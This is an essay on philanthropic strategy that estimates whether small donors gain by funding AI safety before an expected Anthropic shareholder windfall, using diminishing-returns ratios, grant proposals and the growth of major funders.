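The person who guessed that 7% of Anthropic would pay for good AI safety work also made the only numerical estimate for AI safety as a whole. Earlier in 2026, they guessed that doubling the field's yearly spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar (η = 1). They expected spending to rise from about $1 billion to about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell. These guesses give an early-giving ratio of about 2, compared with 10 in Kaufman's example.

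They also thought that the donors had about 30 times as much money as AI safety organisations could spend. Dilution depends on how much donors spend in a year, and they won't spend it all at once, so this doesn't make the ratio 30. The comparison also depends heavily on investment returns. In a later post, the same person estimated that funding AI safety nonprofits until the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cost about $7 billion in today's money, assuming that spending grows by 60% a year and investments double every year. If investments grew by 70% a year instead, the cost would be about $25 billion.

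The number of good projects can grow too. AI safety staff have recently increased by about 40% a year. If the field could use 40% more money equally well by the time yearly spending doubled, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.4.

### Projects that could absorb billions

If donors can find projects that stay useful even when they spend billions on them, the value of a later dollar can't fall below what those projects achieve. The same person's guesses put numbers on this. The unit is one millionth of the benefit of preventing an AI takeover altogether:

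| Use of $1 million | Guess at the good done |
| --- | --- |
| AI safety nonprofits now | 1.5 units |
| AI labour and computing power later, with average investment returns | 0.4 units |
| The same, with better investment returns | about 1 unit |

A donor could hold money until AI is rapidly speeding up research, then pay for AI systems to work on safety. If this does 0.4 units of good, a gift to nonprofits now does almost four times as much, but if it does 1 unit, a gift now does only 1.5 times as much. Both ratios include investment returns. They are upper limits on the advantage of giving now over holding the money, however large the windfall becomes, because a donor who held money could always choose this option.

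These are guesses by one person, who called the figures for AI labour unstable. Donors may not be able to buy enough computing power at the critical time, or to use it well. Most of the difference between a ratio of 1.5 and one of 4 comes from how well the money is invested, which is hard to predict.

Others have proposed ways to spend on this scale. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by an Apollo Research employee writing in a personal capacity, calls for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field over two or three years. Its example begins with a $5 million grant, of which $3 million pays for computing. If extra spending clearly improves an agreed measure of safety, the funder adds $14 million and then, only months later, $108 million.

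Apollo hopes to expand its own work in this way, so the author has a stake in the proposal. One reader worried mainly that a team could improve its score without making AI safer. The author agrees this could happen and suggests stopping any project whose measure turns out to be unreliable. The staged grants would limit a funder's losses on a bad project, but they wouldn't guarantee enough good projects to absorb $50 billion.

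Another list of ideas for very large sums includes these:

| Idea | Rough cost | Possible problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high salaries to hire AI company staff for safety work | $7 billion a year | Many are loyal to their employers or already rich |
| Protective masks for everyone in the United States | $3 billion | They help only against biological threats |
| Advertising and films about AI risk | Up to $500 million a year | Too much advertising could backfire |
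| Computing power for safety researchers outside the AI companies | $100 million a year | Researchers also need staff and equipment to use it |

The person who drew up the list thought there were much better ways to give at the time, and offered it only as a minimum for what money could do. Some of the ideas may fall short of even that minimum. For example, the list includes salaries of $100 million a year each for 50 leading researchers. Each of them would have to achieve 200 times as much as a researcher paid $500,000 to be worth the same per dollar.

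Media campaigns can also use up money without having much effect. One recent documentary about AI earned only about $713,000 in American cinemas, despite good reviews and an Oscar-winning director. People who want to spend billions on media reply that a streaming service could reach far more viewers. That is plausible, but getting more people's attention doesn't always change policy.

The case for giving early would be weaker if AI safety work could reliably use billions of dollars, because later gifts would keep more of their value. If automated safety research already works well enough to use large sums, donors could fund it both now and after the windfall, and timing would matter little. If it doesn't work that well until later, early gifts to nonprofits would keep a limited advantage.

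### Have the large funders already adjusted?

When Kaufman published his argument, a reader objected that the largest funders could see the windfall coming too. They ought to spend more before it arrives and less afterwards, until a dollar does about as much good before the windfall as after it. If they did this perfectly, small donors would gain nothing by giving sooner.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now say they are doing this in global health. Reid, who leads that work at Coefficient Giving, writes that they want to save more lives now, while it costs less than it will once more funders arrive. They have added $3.5 billion to their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, for a total of $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. Moskovitz and Tuna have long wanted to give faster, so they might have spent some of this money early anyway.

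In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI safety giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. By the autumn, it was on track to commit about three times as much as in 2025. It also reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to prevent global catastrophes were made this year. The first reason it gives is that it now expects very powerful AI sooner, and the second is that it expects new donors.

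Other funders have grown as well. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. It projects that Longview Philanthropy will grow from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Some grants are counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the 2026 figures are partly projections. Even so, the field's funding has probably more than doubled before most of Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

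Much of the advantage Kaufman saw may therefore already be gone. If η = 1 and the set of projects is the same, the rise from $550 million to $1.8 billion would mean a dollar in 2025 did 3.3 times as much good as a dollar does now. If the field can now use 40% more money than a year ago with the same effectiveness, the figure is 2.3. A donor who didn't give last December can't recover that advantage by giving quickly this month.

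Many of these grants cover several years, so spending has probably risen less than commitments. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving would give away $2 billion this year across all causes. Its commitments to AI safety and GiveWell alone come to about that much, and it also funds biosecurity, animal welfare and other causes. Some of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, when the windfall should be arriving, so those years may be better funded than the new donors' plans suggest.

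How much of the advantage remains depends on how much more donors will spend each year. The table starts from the $1.6 billion estimate for 2026, sets η at 1 and ignores investment returns. For the new money, it uses the rough estimate that $38 billion of the founders' and staff's pledges, including the match, would go to good AI safety work.

| New money for AI safety | Existing funders | Total per year | Early-giving ratio |
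| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only, spending 5% a year: $0.7 billion | No change | $2.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Founders and staff, spending 5% a year: $1.9 billion | No change | $3.5 billion | 2.2 |
| Founders and staff, spending 5% a year: $1.9 billion | Give $0.5 billion less | $3.0 billion | 1.9 |
| Staff only, spending 25% in the first year: $3.6 billion | No change | $5.2 billion | 3.3 |

The argument between MacAskill and Manifund over when large donors should spend therefore matters to small donors too. According to Manifund, MacAskill suggests giving only 5% by the end of 2029. If the founders and staff gave that share of the $38 billion, they would add about $600 million a year, and the ratio would be about 1.4. If they gave 30% to 50%, as Manifund recommends, they would add $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion a year, and the ratio would be 3.4 to 4.9, or lower if some uses can absorb billions.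 Small donors have less reason to hurry if the large donors wait.

Early spending by large funders also makes it riskier for a small donor to give everything now. In July, Coefficient Giving warned that the future funding behind its decision to spend early might never arrive. It described its $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 as a one-off surge, though it has since promised more. It says it will keep expanding its AI safety funding as long as it finds projects worth backing, but it might have to cut back if the shares crashed.

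Suppose there is a 70% chance that total funding rises to $3.5 billion a year. If funding stays at $1.6 billion in the other 30% of cases, the early-giving ratio is about 1.6. If it falls to $900 million in those cases, because funders have spent money early that nobody replaces, the ratio is about 1.2. With funding at $900 million, a dollar held back would do 1.8 times as much good as one given today, and groups that expanded this year would be looking for money to keep their staff.
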